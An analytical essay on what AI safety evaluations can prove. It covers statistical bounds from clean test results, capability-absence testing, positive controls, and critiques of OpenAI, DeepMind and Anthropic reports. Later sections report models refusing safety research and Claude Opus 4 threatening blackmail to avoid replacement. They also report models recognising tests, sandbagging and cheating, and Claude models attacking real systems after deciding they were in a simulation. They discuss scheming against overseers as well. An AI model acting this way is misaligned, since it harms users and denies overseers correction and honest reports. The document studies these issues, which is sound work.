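Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A model with a failure rate above 3/*n* would get through *n* independent trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this *rule of three* to doctors in a 1983 article, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

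AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. If a model answers all of them harmlessly, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or 1 in 174. If people sent it 100,000 similar requests a month, it might give up to 570 harmful answers.

A model that fails on average once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts (0.999 multiplied by itself 520 times). Testers would need 2,995 prompts to bring that chance below 5%, and 4,603 to bring it below 1%.

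Surgeons had the same problem when they reported series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. Their reports prompted *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder of Hanley's rule published in the *BMJ* in 1995. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) adds that clinical studies with no serious side effects commonly left out the confidence interval, because the usual approximate methods don't work when the count is zero. The simplest method gives an interval from 0 to 0, as if the researchers had proved the treatment perfectly safe.

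An upper bound can be much higher than the best estimate of a model's failure rate. If one model passes all of 100 prompts and another passes all of 3,000, their upper bounds are about 3% and 0.1%, but this thirtyfold difference reflects only how much each was tested. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations to be conservative, and recommends also using everything known beforehand. If the previous version of a model failed on 3 of 10,000 similar prompts and the new version passes all of 520, the new version's failure rate is probably much nearer 0.03% than its upper bound of 0.57%.

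### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026) calculates how far a single test result can change a reader's opinion. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and readers can check it with a calculator.

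Kaur defines a test's *evidential ceiling* as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between two hypotheses, given a limit on how much testing is affordable. The most reassuring result is a clean one, so its likelihood ratio determines how reassuring the test can be. Kaur compares a model that fails at rate *p* with a safer model that fails half as often, since a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then

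[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this is 0.77. The table applies Kaur's formulas for a reader who initially thinks the two rates are equally likely.

| Higher failure rate | Probability of the higher rate after a clean result | Probability of the higher rate after one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| 1 in 200 | 21.3% | 35.2% |
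| 1 in 1,000 | 43.5% | 60.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49.3% | 66.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 49.9% | 66.6% |

A clean result is less informative about rarer harms. If one model fails once in 100,000 prompts and another once in 200,000, both will almost certainly pass a 520-prompt test, so the likelihood ratio for a clean result is very close to 1.

A single failure is informative even when the harm is very rare. In a test of 520 prompts, a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when the higher rate is about 1 in 750. The failure is stronger evidence if the harm is rarer than that, but the clean result is stronger if the harm is more common, because the more dangerous model would probably have failed at least once. At 1 in 500, a clean result divides the odds of the higher rate by 1.7, while one failure multiplies them by only 1.2. The rate at which the two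 results are equally strong is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so with 100,000 prompts it is about 1 in 144,000.

Kaur writes that, at a failure rate of 1 in 100, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. But a model with that rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure also suggests that the model is the safer one, as the first row of the table shows. The same is true whenever the higher rate is above about 0.27%. Because both results are reassuring, a developer cannot use the example to argue that a clean run cancels out a failure. A failure that testers can reproduce also shows that the model can produce the harmful output, which no number of clean results can disprove.

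The figures also depend on Kaur's choice to compare the model with a safer one that fails half as often. If the safer model never failed, the likelihood ratio at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would be 0.59 instead of 0.77. That would still be weak evidence, but testers would need only about half as many prompts to get evidence of a given strength.

### Which claims a test can support

Kaur's table of claims shows how many prompts a tester needs, all with clean results, before making each of several statements.

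| Claim | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below some upper bound | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| The odds of the higher rate have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
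| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A test of any size supports the first claim, but the bound may be too high to be useful. For example, ten harmless answers give an upper bound of 26% on the rate of harmful answers.

Kaur uses the harm from each kind of mistake to decide how far the odds that a model is unsafe need to fall. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. Release is then worth the risk only if the odds are below 1 in 100. The regulator needs 915 clean answers if "unsafe" means failing once in 100 prompts, and 92,097 if it means failing once in 10,000. A regulator who initially thought the model was more likely to be unsafe would need more.

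Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 roughly independent prompts. With that many, a clean result cannot halve the odds that a model has a given failure rate if that rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur doesn't say that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good measurements. But if one is, Kaur thinks developers should stop enlarging the test and rely on other evidence.

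The limit of 100,000 prompts is an assumption. A company could easily have a model write a million, though making them independent would be harder. Testers could also get around the limit by counting something more common than harmful answers, such as borderline ones. If borderline answers were ten times as frequent, testers would learn as much about them from 1,000 prompts as about harmful answers from 10,000. This would help only if models that give fewer borderline answers also give fewer harmful ones.

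A developer may instead want to show that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one, which is harder. Kaur calculates that with 520 prompts per model, testers would have only a 23% chance of detecting a difference between a model that fails on 1% of prompts and one that fails on 0.5%. They would need 3,679 prompts per model to raise this chance to 80%. Finding no significant difference between the models is therefore weak reassurance after a test of this size, even though the same 520 prompts can nearly exclude a failure rate of 1%.

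### Testing whether an ability is absent

Regulators and companies often want to know whether a model has a dangerous ability. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, treats this as a one-sided hypothesis test. Testers first choose a threshold, the success rate at which the ability would matter for policy. They then assume that the model's true success rate is at or above the threshold, and reject that assumption only if the model succeeds so rarely that the result would be very improbable if the assumption were true.

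If the threshold is 1%, for example, and testers accept a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model at that threshold, they need 299 attempts with no successes or 473 attempts with at most one success. "Absent" here means "below 1%", so the threshold works like the margin in an equivalence test.

Testers also need enough attempts to give a safe model a good chance of passing. A test that allows no successes in 299 attempts would fail to clear a model with a true success rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the threshold, 45% of the time. To avoid this, testers can make more attempts and allow a few successes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi describe a sequential version, in which testers check the evidence as they go and stop once it is strong enough. When the ability is absent, this version needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average.

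Testing many abilities creates more opportunities for error. If a model had ten dangerous abilities, each exactly at its threshold, and each test had an independent 5% chance of missing one, the chance of missing at least one would be 40%. The simplest correction, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include, is to divide the 5% among the ten tests, so that each test would need 528 clean attempts instead of 299.

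Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these methods to published results. They found that several widely cited evaluations that reported no sign of an ability were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. For example, an evaluation might support the claim that a model succeeds less than 10% of the time when the policy claim requires less than 1%. The models may have been safe even though these evaluations did not show it.

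### Prompts that are near-copies

All these calculations treat each prompt as a separate trial. But people often write test prompts from templates, changing a few words at a time, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. In the extreme case, 520 prompts might be 52 requests in ten wordings each, and the model might always treat all ten wordings of a request alike. Testers would then have only 52 separate trials, and the upper bound would be 5.6% instead of 0.57%.

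Most cases are less extreme. Statisticians divide the number of prompts by the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 to 1. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones and the upper bound rises to about 2%. Kaur calls this an approximation and recommends that testers also report a bound from a statistical model that includes the correlation.

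Counting several answers to the same prompt causes similar confusion. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report that its model Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal in four of 328 cases. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Four in 328 is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but Anthropic did not report how many of those were harmful. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

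### Prompts unlike real use

Even 100,000 independent prompts give an upper bound on the failure rate only for prompts of the same kind. Suppose testers write every prompt in English, 5% of real attackers' requests are in other languages, and the model fails on 10% of those. Attackers would get a harmful answer 0.5% of the time even if the model never failed in English, and more English prompts would not reveal the problem. This is a realistic worry because researchers have bypassed models' safeguards by translating requests, encoding them, putting them in the past tense or presenting them as role-play.

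To measure how much tests differ from ordinary use, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another popular set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. But the tests concern attackers rather than ordinary users, and Kaur acknowledges that AdvBench could be very unlike everyday conversation and still be quite similar to a real attack. Checking this would require a large collection of real attackers' prompts, and Kaur knows of no public one.

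Public prompts also become less useful over time, because developers can train a model on them, on purpose or by accident. A test that finds no harmful behavior may then show only that the model has learned to refuse those requests. Kaur suggests that independent bodies should keep some prompts secret, and that testers should report how the model performs on reworded prompts and on kinds of attack that are new to it.

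In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a 2026 report from the British government's AI Security Institute, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They simulated the work closely enough that none of the models could reliably distinguish it from real use. They found "no confirmed instances of research sabotage", which is more reassuring than the same result from an obviously artificial test.

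Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to take part in safety research. A model can't secretly sabotage a task it refuses. If a model refused 40 of 100 tasks and showed no sabotage in the other 60, the upper bound on how often it sabotages work it accepts would be about 5%, compared with about 3% if it had accepted all 100 and shown no sabotage.

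### Tests that might not work

Testers may also find nothing because they gave the model poor instructions or too little time, or used a grader that doesn't recognise a dangerous answer. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is successfully using it. A model that performs badly on a test may still have the ability being tested.

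Laboratory scientists address this problem with a *positive control*. A technician who checks drinking water for bacteria also checks a sample with bacteria deliberately added. If the test finds nothing in that sample either, the test is broken. AI testers can do the same by running their test on a model that they know has the ability they are testing for. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the test detects the ability in them. Without that number, Kaur argues, nobody can tell how strongly a clean result suggests that a model lacks the ability.

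Kaur gives an example with invented detection rates. Suppose a team of expert attackers would get a harmful result from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. Testers using a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless answers to get equally strong evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the team would also succeed against 90% of acceptable models, its failure would not change those odds. Testers therefore also need to know how often their method succeeds against acceptable models. This is harder to measure because they first have to find a model they are sure is acceptable.

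In this calculation, the whole attack counts as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, basing each on the answer to the last, has completed one trial, and a second would require another expert to start afresh. Kaur thinks the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour is to count each message as a separate trial.

A positive control can also make a test seem to work better than it does. The test may reveal an ability in the control model but miss it in the model under test, because that model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms.

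AI companies have a reason to take these complaints seriously, since their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, agrees with many of them. It advises testers to bring out a model's abilities properly, use appropriate controls and baselines, and account for statistical uncertainty.

### Where clean results are strong

Some critics doubt that clean results are worth anything. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a completed task shows that a model can do at least that much, but not how much more it could do. Someone may later get the same model to do more with new tools or cleverer instructions. This is a good objection to a claim that nobody could ever get a model to do something dangerous.

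This objection is weaker against a claim about how often a model gives harmful answers to a particular kind of request. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has only a 0.5% chance of passing 520 independent ones, so passing all of them is strong evidence that a model's failure rate on such prompts is below 1%. Kaur found that seven of eight published test suites were large enough that a model with a 1% failure rate would pass less than 5% of the time. (Not all eight measure harmful answers. One checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice quiz.) A few hundred well-chosen prompts can be quite informative about scams, insults and other common kinds of misuse, where a government might reasonably care whether the failure rate is 5% or 0.5%.

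Clean results can also be strong evidence about a model's abilities when it falls far short of the dangerous level. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Better tools might make a weak model somewhat more capable, so the paper asks developers to demonstrate a large margin of safety. If a model cannot write a short working program even with expert help, testers have good reason to think it can't break into a bank's computers on its own. They don't need thousands of attempts at the bank, because the easier task is a much more sensitive test.

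This argument becomes less useful as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect that AI able to automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. Developers would then have to explain why the model would not use those abilities, or why people could stop it.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio takes a middle position in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*. It says the best case against such tests is that they have known weaknesses, including too little effort to bring out a model's abilities, not that they are useless. SecureBio also warns that once regulation depends on a test, a company could suppress its model's score while the underlying ability keeps growing. A positive control would not prevent this if the company chose the control, which is one reason to have outsiders run the test.

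### Rewriting "no harmful outputs were observed"

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, which testers would complete for each kind of harm and each model. These are the main ones:

| What testers report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The kind of harm and who might cause it | A result about fraud says little about malware |
| The method, and what counts as one trial | A hundred messages in one attack are not a hundred trials |
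| Exact numbers of trials and failures, and answers per prompt | Readers can calculate the upper bound themselves |
| How strongly results for related prompts are correlated | Near-copies make a test look bigger than it is |
| The upper bound, with and without that correlation | This is the highest failure rate the data leave reasonably possible |
| Detection rates for a dangerous model and an acceptable one | These determine how much a clean result is worth |
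| The likelihood ratio and the strongest claim it supports | Readers can update their own starting opinion |
| How the prompts compare with real use, and results for new kinds of attack | The bound may not apply to other prompts |
| Whether the harm may be too rare for any affordable test | If so, the developer needs other evidence |

Developers already have most of this information. But in a preliminary review of nine reports by leading AI companies, the newest from May 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number of trials.

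Few people would read 22 fields for every kind of harm, so the summary still needs a sentence that works by itself. Suppose a developer sent a model 520 separately written requests for help with fraud and found no harmful answers. To check the automatic grader, the developer also gave it 200 answers that people had already judged harmful, and it caught 160 of them, or 80%. The true failure rate could therefore be somewhat higher than the rate the grader would detect, so the upper bound is 0.57% divided by 0.8, which is 0.72%, or 1 in 139. Instead of "no harmful outputs were observed", the developer could write:

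> We found no harmful answers to 520 separately written, single-message English requests for help with fraud. The grader caught 80% of known harmful answers. Allowing for that, a failure rate above 1 in 139 is unlikely for such requests (95% upper bound).

The 80% is an estimate, based on the grader catching 160 of 200 known harmful answers. The true rate could plausibly be as low as about 74%, which would raise the bound from 0.72% to 0.78%. It would be a much bigger problem if the grader could catch harmful answers like those 200 but missed the kind this model gives.

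A hurried reader could still misread this sentence as "the model fails once in 139 requests", mistaking the upper bound for an estimate. The developer could prevent that by adding "the true rate may be much lower". If the developer is also worried about a rarer harm, such as one that occurs once in 100,000 requests, they should report that 520 prompts are far too few to tell whether the model would cause it.

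## Company reports: "no evidence found" and "cannot rule out"

AI developers publish their test results in a *system card* (also called a model card), which usually comes out with the model. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published *risk reports*, which go beyond the tests of any one model and which it expects to release every three to six months. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each promised stronger safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough, so they have to decide from their test scores whether a model has reached that point. Until a company concludes that one has, it reports either that it found no sign of a dangerous ability or that it could not rule one out.

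### Three verdicts on biological weapons

In spring 2025, all three companies reported on whether their newest models could help a novice make a biological weapon. Zach Stein-Perlman compared their conclusions with their published results in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website about what AI companies do for safety.

| Verdict | Published results | What readers also needed |
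|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: its newest models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" to produce known biological threats | Four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. The model o3 did well on one, and matched or beat human experts on the other three | Why these scores meant "on the cusp" and not "already able" |
| DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" | Six multiple-choice tests | How well human experts do on them, and what score would have worried DeepMind |
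| Anthropic: "Sonnet 4 remained below the thresholds of concern" | Many tests, often with a threshold for each | What the thresholds mean, and which tests decided the matter |

OpenAI's sentence sounds like a warning, but it also reports a negative finding, that the models had not yet crossed the company's threshold for high risk. Stein-Perlman thought that o3's scores suggested it had. There may have been a good reason to discount the scores, since people using a model that does well on written tests can still fail in the laboratory, as the Active Site trial later showed. But OpenAI did not give this reason or any other.

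Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the three companies' reports against STREAM, a list of what outsiders need to know about a chemical or biological test. (All three researchers had helped to write the list.) Eight of its 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only partly. No report met the remaining seven. The reporting on individual tests met far fewer criteria. Even counting those partly met, DeepMind met at most five of 19 for any one test, and Anthropic at most 11 of 23.

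Some of the omissions change how a reader would interpret a verdict. DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison favors Gemini. A reader who knew these results would probably find "does not yet consistently or completely" less reassuring.

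OpenAI's report contained a null result that may have occurred because the test was too easy to distinguish between the two models. On a multiple-choice test of virology troubleshooting, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which a model has to pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

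None of the three reports said concretely what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic came closest by publishing thresholds for individual tests, but did not explain how they combined into a verdict. This is the most serious gap because if a company would have called its model safe at any score the model was likely to get, the verdict is about as probable for a dangerous model as for a safe one, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Stein-Perlman gives an example of a threshold that seems to have moved. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote of one set of biology tests that it no longer considered them "a valid rule-out evaluation". In the next system card, it reported that its models were below the threshold on those tests and did not mention the earlier statement.

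He also argued that companies underestimate their models because they put too little effort into elicitation. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. DeepMind first gave a model about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then about 0.72 after allowing for several attempts. An attacker can usually try more than once, and Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if a model succeeded at least once in ten tries. A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts would pass that test 65% of the time, but would pass a single-attempt test only 10% of the time.

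Weak elicitation does not mean that a model was dangerous. Stein-Perlman thinks Meta's model was not, and he accepts that DeepMind's scores on hacking tests were low enough to suggest safety. One commenter on his post defended high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require a long memory or learning on the job, so a model could beat experts on them and still be of little practical use. That is a fair reason not to be alarmed by a high score, but it doesn't give the company evidence of safety. Only a low score on such a test would be reassuring, and the biology scores were high.

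No commenter claimed to speak for any of the companies. Reed and colleagues sent their assessment to each company's safety team and considered any disagreements before finishing it. They warn that three reports from one season may not be representative, and it seems to them that reporting has become more detailed over time.

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. The company said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them.

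The safeguards belong to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. They are for models that could substantially help people with a basic technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The policy required them even without proof that a model could do this, if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Anthropic had been able to conclude that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3. Perrigo reports in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, an article for *TIME*, that the company could not do so for Opus 4, which had helped novices significantly more than Google search or earlier models in the company's own trials. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

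Anthropic's policy shifts the burden of proof. If a company adds safeguards only after finding a danger, a weak test works in its favour, because finding nothing counts as a pass. Under Anthropic's policy, a weak test leads to more safeguards, because it can't rule out the danger. A company that wants to avoid adding them therefore has a reason to test its model properly.

The rule also makes sense when a model is probably harmless. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 50 times as much harm as the safeguards cost, and that the safeguards would prevent all of it. The safeguards are then worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2%, so a company should add them whether it puts that chance at 10% or 60%. In either case it could truthfully announce that it "cannot rule out" a danger, and readers could not tell from the announcement which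 estimate it had made.

American analysts also shifted the burden of proof when judging Iraq, but this changed what they believed. Anthropic applied safeguards while still saying it did not know whether the model had reached the threshold. Its decision was also easy to reverse, since it could remove the safeguards if further tests put the model below the threshold.

Journalists reported the decision very differently. Perrigo's article opens by saying that the newest models "might be capable of helping would-be terrorists create bioweapons", and mentions Anthropic's uncertainty only in the sixth paragraph. Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* went much further. In one test, Opus 4 had often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced, and Xataka On reported that Anthropic activated ASL-3 in response. The new measures for users were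 narrowly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a reader of that article would think Anthropic had caught the model doing something dangerous and restricted it as a result.

Fortune (2025) reversed the claim, reporting that Anthropic "hasn't ruled out" that Opus 4 could meet the threshold for ASL-2, the lower level. This looks like a slip, but it is nearly as true as the original, because a company that cannot tell whether its model is above or below a threshold cannot rule out either. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* was the most accurate, though it changed "not yet determined" to say that Opus 4 "hasn't technically passed" the threshold.

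Anthropic was also fairly open that its ASL-3 safeguards do not remove the danger. It writes that its protection is weaker where an attacker needs only a little guidance from a model, or uses an approach to weapons that the company has not focused on. It considers such attacks less likely, and says that its standard "does not require us to achieve strong assurance" against them.

### DeepMind's argument that Gemini cannot scheme

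In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for a much stronger claim than "cannot rule out". They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. They presented this as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An inability argument is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the model's aims.

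The case has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both *stealth* as good as that of the most capable people and basic *situational awareness*. Stealth here means acting without its overseers noticing, and situational awareness means understanding what it is and where it is running.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, because it did badly on tasks designed to measure them.

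The case holds if Gemini lacks either enough stealth or enough awareness, but it is weaker if one flaw could spoil the tests for both. If the tests left a 20% chance that Gemini had enough stealth and a 20% chance that it had enough awareness, and the two were independent, the chance that it had both would be 4%. With a shared flaw, such as poor elicitation, that chance could be as high as 20%.

For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining the argument with methods from older safety-critical industries. They asked whether each set of results would be more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. A likelihood ratio expresses this comparison as a number, but they answered in words because they thought any numbers would be too subjective. They found "moderate"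 support for the claim that Gemini does not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only "weak" support for the claim that it lacks them in real use.

They say the gap exists because DeepMind observed behaviour on specific tasks but claimed that the model lacks an underlying ability. The awareness tasks were narrow, and the stealth tests overlapped more than their number suggests. DeepMind also did not specify what tools or accumulated information Gemini would have when DeepMind staff used it, and did not prove that the model had performed as well as it could.

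Taken to its limit, this objection would invalidate every test, since a test only shows what happened during the test. Failure is still strong evidence of inability when the failed task is much easier than the one people care about. Readers therefore need to know how much easier DeepMind's tasks are than deceiving the people who run a real company. If the tasks are about as hard as that, a slightly better prompt or a new tool might change the result.

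Barrett and colleagues also disputed the first step, which relies on the idea that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. They cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone having to hide anything. Their other main example, a bad software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers themselves set as the financial threshold for severe harm.

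The case will also go out of date. It depends on the model lacking certain abilities, and DeepMind is working to build some of them because customers want a model that understands its situation. Barrett and colleagues ask for a statement of what observations would make the case invalid.

They nevertheless praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument, listing some of its weaknesses and releasing the tests. DeepMind clarified its main claim for them and had a chance to comment on a draft. They could not tell whether the company had used the case in deciding to release Gemini or regarded it only as research, which affects how strict a reviewer should be.

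### Models that recognise a test

All these verdicts assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which makes a clean result less informative about its intentions. It may also deliberately perform below its ability (*sandbagging*), which makes a low score less informative about what it can do. In both cases the likelihood ratio moves towards 1 but not past it, as with Iraq's skill at hiding things.

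Estimates of how often models recognise tests depend heavily on how researchers measure recognition. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. That September, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. The true share may be higher, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. But none of the four models in the UK AI Security Institute's sabotage tests could reliably tell the simulation from real use. These figures are for 2025 models, and newer ones may well be better at recognising tests. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that recognition "may be more prevalent than we believe".

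A rate of 13% would matter little if the model were equally likely to recognise any test. If it passes 500 independent tests and testers discard the 13% it seemed to recognise as tests, the upper bound on its failure rate rises only from 0.6% to 0.7%. But if the model recognised precisely the tests in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, its passes could be seriously misleading. An average over all conversations can't distinguish these two cases. A model that was hiding misbehaviour would also have more reason to look for signs of a test, so the rate for ordinary models is weak evidence about such a model.

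Testers can look for underperformance directly. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR describes using AI to review the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced while working, and judges the model unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The review also detected many cases of GPT-5 cheating, which makes the negative finding more credible because it shows that the method could catch at least one kind of misbehaviour. The check is incomplete, since a model might reason openly about cheating but not about holding back.

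Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. In 2026, Claude models attacked real outside systems during cybersecurity tests after being told that they were in a simulation. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes the company's account of one model, Mythos 5. The model correctly worked out that its action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". According to the letter, the earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic began reviewing its test records only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In June, Anthropic could have honestly said that it knew of no such incidents, even though at least one had already happened.

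### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states that "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Roughly, this means that Anthropic's models probably do not have seriously harmful aims that persist across most situations and that the company has failed to notice. The report supports this conclusion with four claims. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's assessment of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour and a review of how the company trained the current models each make it "somewhat unlikely".

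If a reader starts at 20% and each of these four reasons independently halves the odds, the reader ends at about 1.5%. But the reasons are not fully independent. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed misalignment in them, which depends on much the same kind of testing as the current assessment. If the overlap means the four reasons together have only the effect of two independent ones, the reader ends at about 6%. "Very unlikely" could describe either figure, though a government might treat them differently.

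Anthropic has become less confident since its first risk report in February. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its February rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, because it had missed a gap in its safeguards when it gave that rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters had been off in contractors' conversations for eleven months. A rating that relies on safeguards should therefore include evidence that someone has checked they are on.

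Anthropic's policy has an early warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold this way: a company would cross it if it observed or expected progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI was a plausible cause. In the most disputed sentence of the August report's public version, Anthropic wrote that its research had sped up significantly because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

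The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to this version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

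"Not yet" is too definite for an estimate slightly below a threshold, because the true figure could be above it. If the central estimate were 1.9, with a typical error of 0.3 in either direction, there would be a 37% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic's private wording was better because it conveyed this uncertainty, which the public wording left out. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported "early signs" of acceleration, a mild description of research that had nearly doubled in speed.

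METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. Earlier the same week, as Cotra notes, Anthropic had stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The August sentence may have been correct at the time, but these later statements suggest that readers in August should have heard how close the company was.

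METR (2026) had made a related criticism in its spring review of the February report. It agreed that the risk from automated research was low but did not think the evidence established this. METR pointed out that people tend to give poorly calibrated answers to surveys like the one Anthropic had used. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it. The August dispute was about this same possibility.

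Outside reviewers can correct a company's claims only if they see enough of the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. For the research section, METR also had unreleased models' test scores, internal training metrics and interviews with staff. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers speed up. METR acknowledged that readers therefore had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of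 METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

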